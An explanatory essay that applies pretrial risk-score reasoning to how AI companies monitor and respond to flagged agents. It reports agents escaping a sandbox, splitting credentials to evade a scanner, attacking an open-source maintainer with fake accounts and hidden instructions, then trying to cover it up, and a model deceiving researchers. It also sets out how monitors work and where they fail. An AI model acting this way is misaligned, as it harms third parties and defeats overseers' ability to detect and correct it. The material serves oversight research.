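A court that adds reminders, support and step-down rules changes how often defendants miss court, so a risk score built from older cases gradually becomes less accurate. Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, call the results "zombie predictions". A tool trained on data from an old bail system can't reflect the benefits of later reforms, so it tends to overestimate risk.

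In Santa Clara County, 20.7 percent of clients without text reminders got at least one warrant, compared with 17.6 percent of those assigned to get texts. A score fitted to the first group would overstate the risk in the second by about 18 percent. This error may be widespread, because the PSA dates from 2013 and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a 2020 report that nearly half of American counties had introduced reminders or planned to.

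An outdated score makes every further response look more useful than it is. If text reminders cut defendants' risk of missing court from 35 to 28 percent, jailing 100 of them prevents at most 28 absences, but a court using the old score would expect to prevent 35.

Multiplying every score by 0.85 would correct Santa Clara's average, but not necessarily the ranking. If texts cut the risk of forgetful defendants from 40 to 20 percent, and the risk of defendants without transport from 30 to 29 percent, the old ranking would still give forgetful defendants priority for rides, although the others now need them more.

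A court can also make the opposite mistake. If it fits a new score to people who already get texts and then subtracts the effect of texts again, it will underestimate the risk. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore state which responses were in use when the data were collected.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A court that responds to a high risk score with help makes the predicted outcome less likely. Either way, people then judge the model on data that its predictions helped to produce.

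Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the cases and outcomes that arise when the court uses those settings, and ℓ for the prediction error on a case Z. The settings θ* are stable if

θ* = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ*)}[ℓ(Z; θ)]

No other settings would better predict the outcomes that occur while the court uses θ*. Retraining a stable model on new data produces the same model.

Retraining can reach such a point, as in this invented example. Without help, 40 percent of a court's defendants would miss court. The court gives more help to people with higher scores, and each point of score lowers the risk by half a percentage point. With a score of 40, only 20 percent miss court. After the court retrains the model, the score drops to 20, defendants get less help, and 30 percent miss court. Further rounds give 25 percent, then 27.5, and the score settles at about 26.7, where the prediction matches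 the outcome.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly outcomes shift when the model changes, and γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the error measure. In the invented court, γ/β is 1 with squared error and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds.

Repeated retraining fails to settle on a stable score if the court uses a sharp threshold. For example, if the court helps only people who score at least 30, and help halves their risk, people who score 40 get help and 20 percent of them are absent. The retrained model gives them a score of 20, so they get no help and 40 percent are absent. Their score alternates between 40 and 20 for as long as the court keeps retraining.

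Even when retraining converges, it only makes the predictions match the outcomes. At the stable score, 26.7 percent of the invented defendants miss court, compared with 20 percent if the court had kept acting on the original score of 40. The extra help given at a score of 40 costs money. The cost rule determines whether that help is worth buying, but retraining does not apply that rule. Perdomo and colleagues also define an optimal model, which can differ from a stable one, but it too minimizes prediction error rather than harm, and a court could make almost no prediction errors by jailing everyone and predicting perfect attendance.

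*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test could distinguish from the truth. Accuracy after a tool's launch is therefore poor evidence that the tool helps anyone. To measure its benefit, a court has to compare outcomes with and without the tool. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that Perdomo and colleagues' framework leaves out the case where no model is used, so it can't be used to define the effect of introducing one.

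### Retraining without withdrawing useful help

The drop in help in the invented court has a medical parallel. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical population that starts vaccinating against influenza because the predicted risk is high. A model trained on later data predicts a low risk, and a careless reader concludes that nobody needs the vaccine. The paper also shows that a better fitting method can appear to perform worse than its predecessor once people act on the scores, so an agency might reject an improvement. Similarly, a company that retrains an AI model in response to a monitor's flags changes the behavior that the monitor has to detect.

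Liley and colleagues suggest three remedies. An agency can model the effects of its responses explicitly, which requires good records of who received which response. It can keep the score fixed and adjust the responses directly. Or it can choose a random hold-out group for whom it calculates no score, and train the next model on that group's data.

A hold-out group must be large enough to keep the next model accurate, but everyone in it goes without the benefit of the score. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) studies this trade-off and concedes that the method "appears ethically tenuous". It argues that a hold-out group limits the harm of inaccurate predictions to a few people, while the alternatives spread it across everyone.

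That defense is weak for reminders. If Santa Clara's public defender withheld texts from 1,000 clients, about 24 more would get a warrant at the first court date, and about 14 more would go to jail. A court that plans to text everyone permanently only needs to estimate the risk with texts. A hold-out group is easier to justify for a response in short supply, such as rides, because some people would go without it anyway.

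To check its estimate, a county needs only about 350 released defendants with the same score. That is enough to measure a risk of about 35 percent to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The county should start a new count after any major change in its responses.

### The missing outcomes of people in jail

Retraining the model cannot reveal whether a detained defendant would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome, or label.

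The missing information is mostly about people whom a tool would treat more leniently than a judge did. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. If an officer approved a loan that an algorithm would have refused, the company could use the repayment record to check which decision was right. It had no such record for loans that the officer refused and the algorithm would have approved.

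*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examines 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. When the judge denied bail, only 0.01 percent of cases recorded a missed court date. A model trained on these records as they stand will learn that the people judges most want to detain almost never miss court. The paper compares five ways of handling cases in which detention probably determined the outcome.

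| Treatment of these cases | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome | Detained defendants would have come if released |
| Count all of them as missed dates | None would have come |
| Leave them out | They are a random sample of all cases |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them | The data include everything that influenced the decision, and everyone had some chance of release |
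| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants | People who look similar in the data behave similarly |

The choice changed the predictions, sometimes more than switching to a different type of model did. Testing the models on released defendants doesn't show which treatment is right, because all five performed about equally poorly, with a correlation of around 0.1 between prediction and outcome.

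A standard correction gives more weight to released defendants who resemble detained ones, but both of its assumptions are doubtful in court. It assumes that the data include everything judges act on, but according to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), judges probably also use unrecorded information, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing. It also assumes that every defendant has some chance of release, but according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), some have practically none, so there are no comparable released defendants to give weight to. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can get exact answers if both assumptions hold, but otherwise only partial ones.

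Comparing lenient and strict judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, provides better evidence. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out formally what such comparisons can establish. But they provide no evidence about defendants whom every judge detains. Some researchers fill that gap by assuming that people whom decision-makers consistently reject would have had bad outcomes. This assumption may improve a prediction, but researchers can't use it to test whether the judges were right.

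A more cautious method is to report a range. For example, a court releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court. A tool would release the same 70 and 10 more. The absence rate among the people the tool releases would be 17.5 percent if none of the extra 10 missed court and 30 percent if all of them did. If the court would accept a rate of 30 percent, it can adopt the tool without resolving the uncertainty. If it would accept only 20 percent, it needs more evidence.

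Retraining calls for similar caution. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a model retrained only on people with observed outcomes can end up as far as mathematically possible from the model that complete data would produce, even if predictions don't affect behavior. The paper proposes setting a plausible range for each missing outcome and training for the worst case within those ranges. The possible error shrinks as the ranges narrow and as fewer outcomes are missing. In a lending simulation, this method did nearly as well as training with every outcome known. A court using it would still have to justify the ranges it chose.

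D'Amour explains that a randomized trial like Dane County's can determine exactly how much the scores change the judges' error rate, even though the outcomes of detained people are missing. The same trial gives only a range for how much the error rate would change if the algorithm decided alone.

### How many people a trial needs

A court can learn what a response does by assigning it at random among people who qualify. It should then compare everyone assigned to the response with everyone who wasn't, including people whose text never arrived or who didn't take the ride. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

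n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the expected rate of the bad outcome without the response and p₂ the rate with it. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

In Santa Clara, text messages lowered the warrant rate at the first court date from 12.1 to 9.7 percent. For an effect of that size, the formula gives about 2,640 people per group. The table shows three other cases.

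| Outcome | Without response | With response | People per group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warrant at first date, as in Santa Clara | 12.1% | 9.7% | 2,640 |
| The same with half the effect | 12.1% | 10.9% | 11,100 |
| Jailed for a missed date, from an earlier manuscript on Santa Clara | 6.2% | 4.8% | 4,160 |
| Missed first hearing, cut by a fifth from Seattle's rate | 42% | 33.6% | 520 |

Santa Clara's trial had 2,811 people in one group and 2,898 in the other, which was just enough to detect the effect on warrants. It had only about a 64 percent chance of detecting the effect on jail. Brough and colleagues' transit pilot in King County had 468 people and could reliably detect only a fall of about 12 percentage points or more, far more than a bus pass seems likely to achieve. With the planned 4,000 people, it could have detected a fall of about 4 points.

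Poor delivery shrinks the effect a trial can measure, and detecting half the effect takes roughly four times as many people. If only 53 percent of phone numbers work, as in Shasta County, a trial needs about three and a half times as many people as it would if every number worked. Correcting the numbers first is probably cheaper. Assigning whole days or courtrooms at random is easier for staff than assigning individuals, but it requires more people because cases heard together tend to resemble each other.

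### Measure the harm as well as attendance

Court attendance is a convenient outcome to measure, but a response can improve it and still do harm. Detention improves attendance by holding people in jail. Weekly check-ins might bring 5 more of every 100 people to court but send 10 to jail for missing check-ins. Researchers running a trial should therefore count all the days participants spend in jail, including those before release, after a warrant and for breaking a condition. If they can link the trial data to other records, they should also count convictions and lost jobs.

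An arrest on a warrant may come months or years after the missed court date, so a trial that stops after three months would miss many of the resulting jail stays. The length of those stays also varies widely, so a trial usually needs more people to detect a change in the average stay than to detect a change in attendance.

A small manual check can help show whether court records measure what their labels suggest. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used judges' orders to hold clients as their measure of jailing. They looked up 41 clients a few days after court and found that 16 of the 18 with such orders were in jail, compared with 1 of the 23 without.

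The researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, because this makes it easier to dismiss chance results such as the transit pilot's rise in warrants. They should also record absences separately from warrants, because warrants depend partly on the court's own rules.

### When a trial isn't possible

A small county may take years to process 5,280 eligible defendants. It can join other counties in running the same trial, or draw lots for the order in which courtrooms start a new program. The second option suits officials who refuse to withhold a program permanently, because every courtroom eventually gets it.

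If nobody will randomize, the next best evidence comes from comparisons that already exist. A county with a fixed score cutoff can compare people just above and just below it, as researchers did with Wisconsin's dropout warnings. A county that changes its rules for only some charges can use the other charges to account for general trends, as Ouss and Stevenson did in Philadelphia. Both methods give much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison.

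A court with no local evidence can still calculate how well a response must work to justify its cost. In the earlier invented example, support costs 200 and a missed court date costs 10,000. For defendants with a 35 percent risk, support pays for itself if it removes at least 5.7 percent of that risk. Nobody has shown that rides or childcare achieve this, but the requirement is modest, the likely harm is small, and the court can stop the program if attendance doesn't improve.

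The same calculation can make a trial unnecessary. Detention at a cost of 13,800 fails it even if it prevents every absence.

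## List the responses to a flagged AI agent

A company whose monitor flags an AI agent has at least as many options as a court that receives a high risk score. It can write a line in a log or withdraw the model from all users. The table lists nine responses, roughly from mild to severe. A false positive here means that the agent was doing what its user wanted.

| Response | When it takes effect | Can the company undo it? | Cost of a false positive | Who pays |
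|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | After the action | Yes | Almost nothing | Monitoring company |
| Alert the operator | Minutes after the action | Yes | Staff time, some loss of privacy | Operator and user |
| Refuse one action and say why | Before the action | Yes | One retry | User |
| Ask a human | Before the action, once someone answers | Yes | An interruption, and less attention to the next request | User |
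| Narrow permissions | From the next action | Yes | Slower work until someone restores access | User and operator |
| Pause the session | Often after the action | Yes, if the user can resume | The wait for a review | User and reviewers |
| End the session | Often after the action | No | A review, and possibly all the work so far | User or developer |
| Withdraw the model | Hours to weeks later | Yes | Loss of the model for everyone | Company and all users |
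| Retrain the model | Weeks or months later | Only by going back to an old version | Training costs, perhaps a less useful model | Company and future users |

A company can undo most of these responses, but it often can't undo what the agent did before they took effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which staff told a model to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

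### Log the flag and alert someone

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a language model reviewed each session, including the agent's written reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It gave suspicious sessions a category and a severity level and alerted staff, who investigated. In five months, the system covered tens of millions of sessions and raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming.

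That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to look at each one. A false positive takes an employee's time and exposes a colleague's session to a human reader. But the system could not prevent anything, because the session was already over. OpenAI also acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure how much misconduct the monitor misses in real use, so the lack of top-level alerts is only weak evidence that nothing serious happened.

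An alert can still lead to a useful repair. After getting an "Access is denied" error, one agent tried to disguise its actions by splitting them into small steps. OpenAI found that its standing instructions to the agent had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less common but did not stop. Rewriting instructions costs far less than retraining a model, and the company can reverse the change in minutes.

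Outside developers can also get alerts through OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. The alert contains only an identification number, which the developer's software uses to fetch the details. OpenAI gives at most a category of concern, and sometimes no reason, and it doesn't provide a transcript. A developer who hasn't kept records of what the agent did will have trouble finding out whether the flag was right.

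### Refuse one action and explain why

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, the classifier, checks risky commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that routine steps, such as reading files or editing the project's own code, skip this check. If the classifier refuses a command, the session continues, and the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the refusal.

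In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next.

The classifier works in two stages. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, a fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut this to 0.4 percent, but it also cleared some dangerous actions, so the share of real overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. Because the 17 percent comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

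A false-positive rate of 0.4 percent is tolerable largely because the response is mild. If errors are independent, a session of 100 harmless actions has a 33 percent chance of at least one false positive, so ending the session at every flag would needlessly end about a third of such sessions. With auto mode, the agent has to retry once for each false positive, and it usually finds another way.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from the system's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. If people had approved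 actions by hand, all 720 would have required an interruption.

These rates will not hold for every kind of work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test of auto mode with 128 constructed scenarios. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81 percent, and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones, or 20 percent. This is a secondhand account of a small test. Some of the missed actions were of kinds that the classifier never checks, but it also missed 70 percent of the unauthorized actions of the kinds it does check.

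### Ask a human

Both companies bring in a person after repeated refusals. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running unattended, the program ends. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

A Codex user who thinks a refusal was wrong can approve one retry of exactly that action. The reviewing model receives the user's approval but can refuse again if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. These restrictions limit the damage if the user is mistaken.

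Asking a human about every risky action can be less safe than leaving the decision to a classifier, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of them. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks, and the researchers replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same ones.

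Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users, and Anthropic has an interest in the result, but neither fact readily explains the decline. So besides taking a few seconds to answer, an unnecessary question makes the user less likely to notice the next dangerous command.

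People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Some of these rejections must reflect taste, but they show that users read the plans. An operator who wants human judgment may get more of it by asking once about the plan than by asking fifty times about single commands.

### Narrow the agent's permissions

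An operator can also let the agent keep working with less access. Most such limits are in place before any flag. By default, auto mode trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the code repositories linked to it, and Anthropic lets organizations add other places they trust. There are some actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside site, whatever the user has asked for. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

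Claude Code also narrows an agent's permissions in response to flags. Once the agent reaches the limit on refusals, the classifier's approval is no longer enough, and the user has to approve the agent's actions by hand. If the refusals were false positives, the user has a slower session and more requests to read because of the classifier's mistakes.

OpenAI narrowed permissions on a much larger scale in the summer of 2026, after its models took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Many harmless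 research projects had to wait.

### Pause or end the session

Checking one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. In another incident with OpenAI's long-running model, a scanner blocked an action because it contained a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so that the whole credential never passed through the scanner. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the entire session and can pause it. The user then reviews what happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version cautious and later tuned it to interrupt less often.

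OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) announced similar monitoring for outside customers whenever its new model, GPT-6 Astra, uses tools. The response to a flag depends on how the customer connects to the model. The table combines OpenAI's developer guide with its help page, *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* The last three rows concern APIs, which let a developer's own software send requests to the model.

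| How the customer uses the model | Response to a flag |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex, in the usual case | Pause, after which the user can read the findings and may be able to continue |
| On a phone, or with an agreement that OpenAI keeps no data | End, with no detailed explanation |
| Responses API, with a feature that links requests into one conversation | Block on further requests, with no general way to resume |
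| Responses API, without such a feature | Alert only, if the developer has set alerts up |
| Chat Completions API | None, because this monitor doesn't cover it |

OpenAI can stop a Responses API conversation only if it can recognize the next request as part of that conversation. It can do so when the developer uses one of three features that carry the conversation over from one request to the next. Otherwise each request looks new, and OpenAI can only report the problem.

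A stop may also come too late, because the monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working. By the time the monitor raises a flag, the agent may already have deleted a file or sent data, and stopping it does not undo this. An alert marked as paused confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, so the developer still has to check whether the agent stopped. A monitor that reviewed each action before the agent took it could prevent more harm, but it would also delay every harmless action.

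False positives do much more harm because there is no general way to resume an interrupted agent. Suppose a false alarm stops an agent six hours into a long job. If the user can resume after a ten-minute review, they lose ten minutes. If not, somebody has to work out which steps the agent finished, decide which are safe to repeat and start a new session, and most of the six hours may be lost. OpenAI tells developers not to retry a blocked job automatically, so even a false alarm needs a person's attention. Developers and their customers bear nearly all of this harm, much as defendants bear most of the harm of an unnecessary night in jail.

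Inside OpenAI, the response to the most serious flags has become much stricter since March. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers that run before any human responds. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

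Under this rule, staff don't need proof of misconduct to act, which limits how long a real attack can continue. A false positive also leads to a pause if staff can't resolve it within half an hour. The monitoring uses computing power whether or not it finds anything, and OpenAI estimates the amount at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use.

### Withdraw or retrain the model

Pausing one session does little good if the same model is likely to misbehave in the next one. After the incidents with the long-running model, OpenAI paused all internal access to it. Staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. When they recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access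 and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

Only a limited group of staff had been using the model, so the pause inconvenienced few people. Retraining could cause harm that is harder to notice. If a company trains a model on false positives, the model may learn to avoid legitimate work, which would make it slightly less useful to every later user.

A company can also withdraw a model permanently. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. For two weeks, OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning, a training stage in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the attack alone had probably cost $4 million to $15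 million.

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and confirmed that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October and expected it to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

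This decision followed a series of tests, so it rested on far more evidence than a single flag. If it was a mistake, OpenAI lost sales and its customers had to wait for a better model. In the meantime, they could still use GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month. The wait was probably less than seven weeks, because OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, appeared on November 17. Withdrawing a model that customers already rely on would do more harm, because their agents would stop working until the customers switched to another model.

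## Choose a response to a flagged AI agent

A company can choose among these responses using the same rule for weighing harms as a court. Its choice often differs from the court's because serious misconduct by an agent is rare and stopping a session usually does little harm.

### An example with a million sessions

Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions, and 100 of them would each do harm worth 20,000. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful sessions and mistakenly flags 9,999 legitimate ones. Stopping a legitimate session costs its user 50 in lost work, and a brief hold or a question costs 1. Like the court's prices, these figures are invented.

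| Response to each flag | Harm prevented | Cost of the response | Net saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Log it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop the session | 1,800,000 | 500,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Ask a human who stops 70% of harmful sessions | 1,260,000 | 10,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Ask a human who stops 20% of harmful sessions | 360,000 | 10,000 | 350,000 |
| Hold the action, check again, stop what remains | 1,710,000 | 35,000 | 1,675,000 |

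The second check in the last row keeps 95 percent of the correct flags and clears 95 percent of the false ones. The company then stops about 586 sessions instead of 10,089. About one in seven of the stopped sessions is harmful, compared with fewer than one in a hundred without the check.

Stopping every flagged session is a reasonable choice even though more than 99 percent of the flags are wrong. A needless stop does so much less harm than a harmful session that stopping is worthwhile if just 1 flag in 400 is right.

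Even a human reviewer who never stopped a legitimate session would have to stop 73 percent of the harmful ones to match automatic stopping. Reviewers who caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, as the paid testers in Anthropic's study did, would save this company only about 235,000.

Compared with stopping at once, the second check saves about 465,000, mostly by avoiding needless stops, but lets an average of 4.5 more harmful sessions continue. It is better if each harm costs less than about 103,000. If the harms were a thousand times larger, at 20 million each, stopping at once would be better by about 89.5 million.

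The calculation assumes that the flagged action can wait until the second check ends.

Anthropic ran a two-stage check in 2026, after finding that Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, so fewer than one in two million of the transcripts Claude reviewed contained an incident that serious.

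Anthropic was looking for past incidents, so the delay did not harm users. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four incidents, because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that Anthropic didn't realize had internet access. A second check cannot correct an omission like this, because it reviews only what the first stage passes on.

### Find out why the agent did it

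The right response also depends on why the agent acted as it did. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute says that monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorized actions and strategies that nobody approved. These suggest three possible causes of a flagged action.

| Likely cause | Typical sign | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread its instructions | The task was ambiguous, and a clarification changes what the agent does | Refuse the action, clarify the task and let the agent continue |
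| The agent lacked permission and found a way around the limit | An access error came just before the flagged action | Block the workaround and ask the user whether to grant access |
| The agent had the relevant facts and went ahead | A clarification changes nothing | Stop the session, remove the access and examine the model |

The causes can be hard to tell apart, as AISI found after an incident in its own tests. In July 2026, it was testing how well Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could hack into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

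In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and it tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. A student in Texas saw the code and warned the maintainer. The agent then tried to hide what it had done and discredit the student from another fake account, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

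A misunderstanding was a plausible explanation at first. The agent had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and had not thought it necessary to tell the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). A week after the discovery, AISI still didn't know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

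If the agent had misunderstood, telling it the truth should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They went back to the moment before the agent submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, agents work from a summary of what they have done so far, and the researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary. These stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue in a simulation, 25 times for each number of clarifications they tried.

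The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When asked directly, with about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack was outside the task and would harm a real person, so it had not missed the information.

A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent, and even the low end is far too high for an attack on a stranger.

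Court reminders help people who would come if they remembered the date. Mythos 5 had the equivalent of a reminder and carried on anyway. For an agent like this, explaining the harm is a poor response and a clear rule is better. Of the three responses, only removing internet access doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

### Do not rely on the agent's explanation

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the exercise. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep one. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue its task. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but didn't have the training records to check.

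Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have raised a flag, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. In the invented example, the second check has to keep at least 74 percent of the correct flags to do better than stopping the agent immediately. A check that clears flags because of the agent's excuses could easily fall below that. It is safer to let the agent's reasoning add to suspicion but never clear a flag by itself.

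Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend that testers count bad behavior as evidence of a fault even when the model describes its surroundings as a simulation. Such descriptions sometimes appear in ordinary work too, and OpenAI found them in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic.

Two agents can also have clean records for different reasons. In a larger experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges in which they could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. None of the other six tried in more than 8 percent, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But when GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Giving GPT-5.5 more access might therefore remove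 the only thing preventing an attack.

Opus 5.5's result is not fully reassuring either, because Anthropic's newer models often suspected that the challenge was a test of their alignment and might behave worse when they don't suspect one. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain because its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs. All of these diagnoses rely on what models write about themselves, and the experiments cover only cybersecurity tasks.

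Diagnosis also takes time. AISI published its findings almost three months after it discovered the incident. An operator who sees a serious flag should therefore stop the agent first and then use the diagnosis to decide whether and how it may resume.

### Retrain the model on the cause

Once a company has confirmed a fault, it may want to train the fault out of the model. The obvious method is to train the model on good responses to situations like the flagged one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports trying this at Anthropic with older Claude models. In the tests used, the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

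Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced misbehavior on the tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the training examples also included careful reasoning about why the bad option was wrong, misbehavior fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1 percent.

But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits covering other situations. The company also loses a useful test. A low score was evidence of generally good behavior before training, but afterward it may show only that the model has learned to handle that kind of test.

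A less direct method generalized better. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which had no tools and no incentive to misbehave, gave thoughtful advice. This data improved the test scores as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the separate audit. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Misbehavior rose to 19 percent when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it.

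Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a known trick for getting around a model's safeguards. For broader problems, they look for the root cause, test their explanation with experiments, and judge possible remedies on tests unlike the training data. A company that trains on flagged sessions should likewise keep some kinds of misconduct out of the training data. These held-out cases serve the same purpose as the hold-out group for a retrained risk score, but nobody has to go without help.

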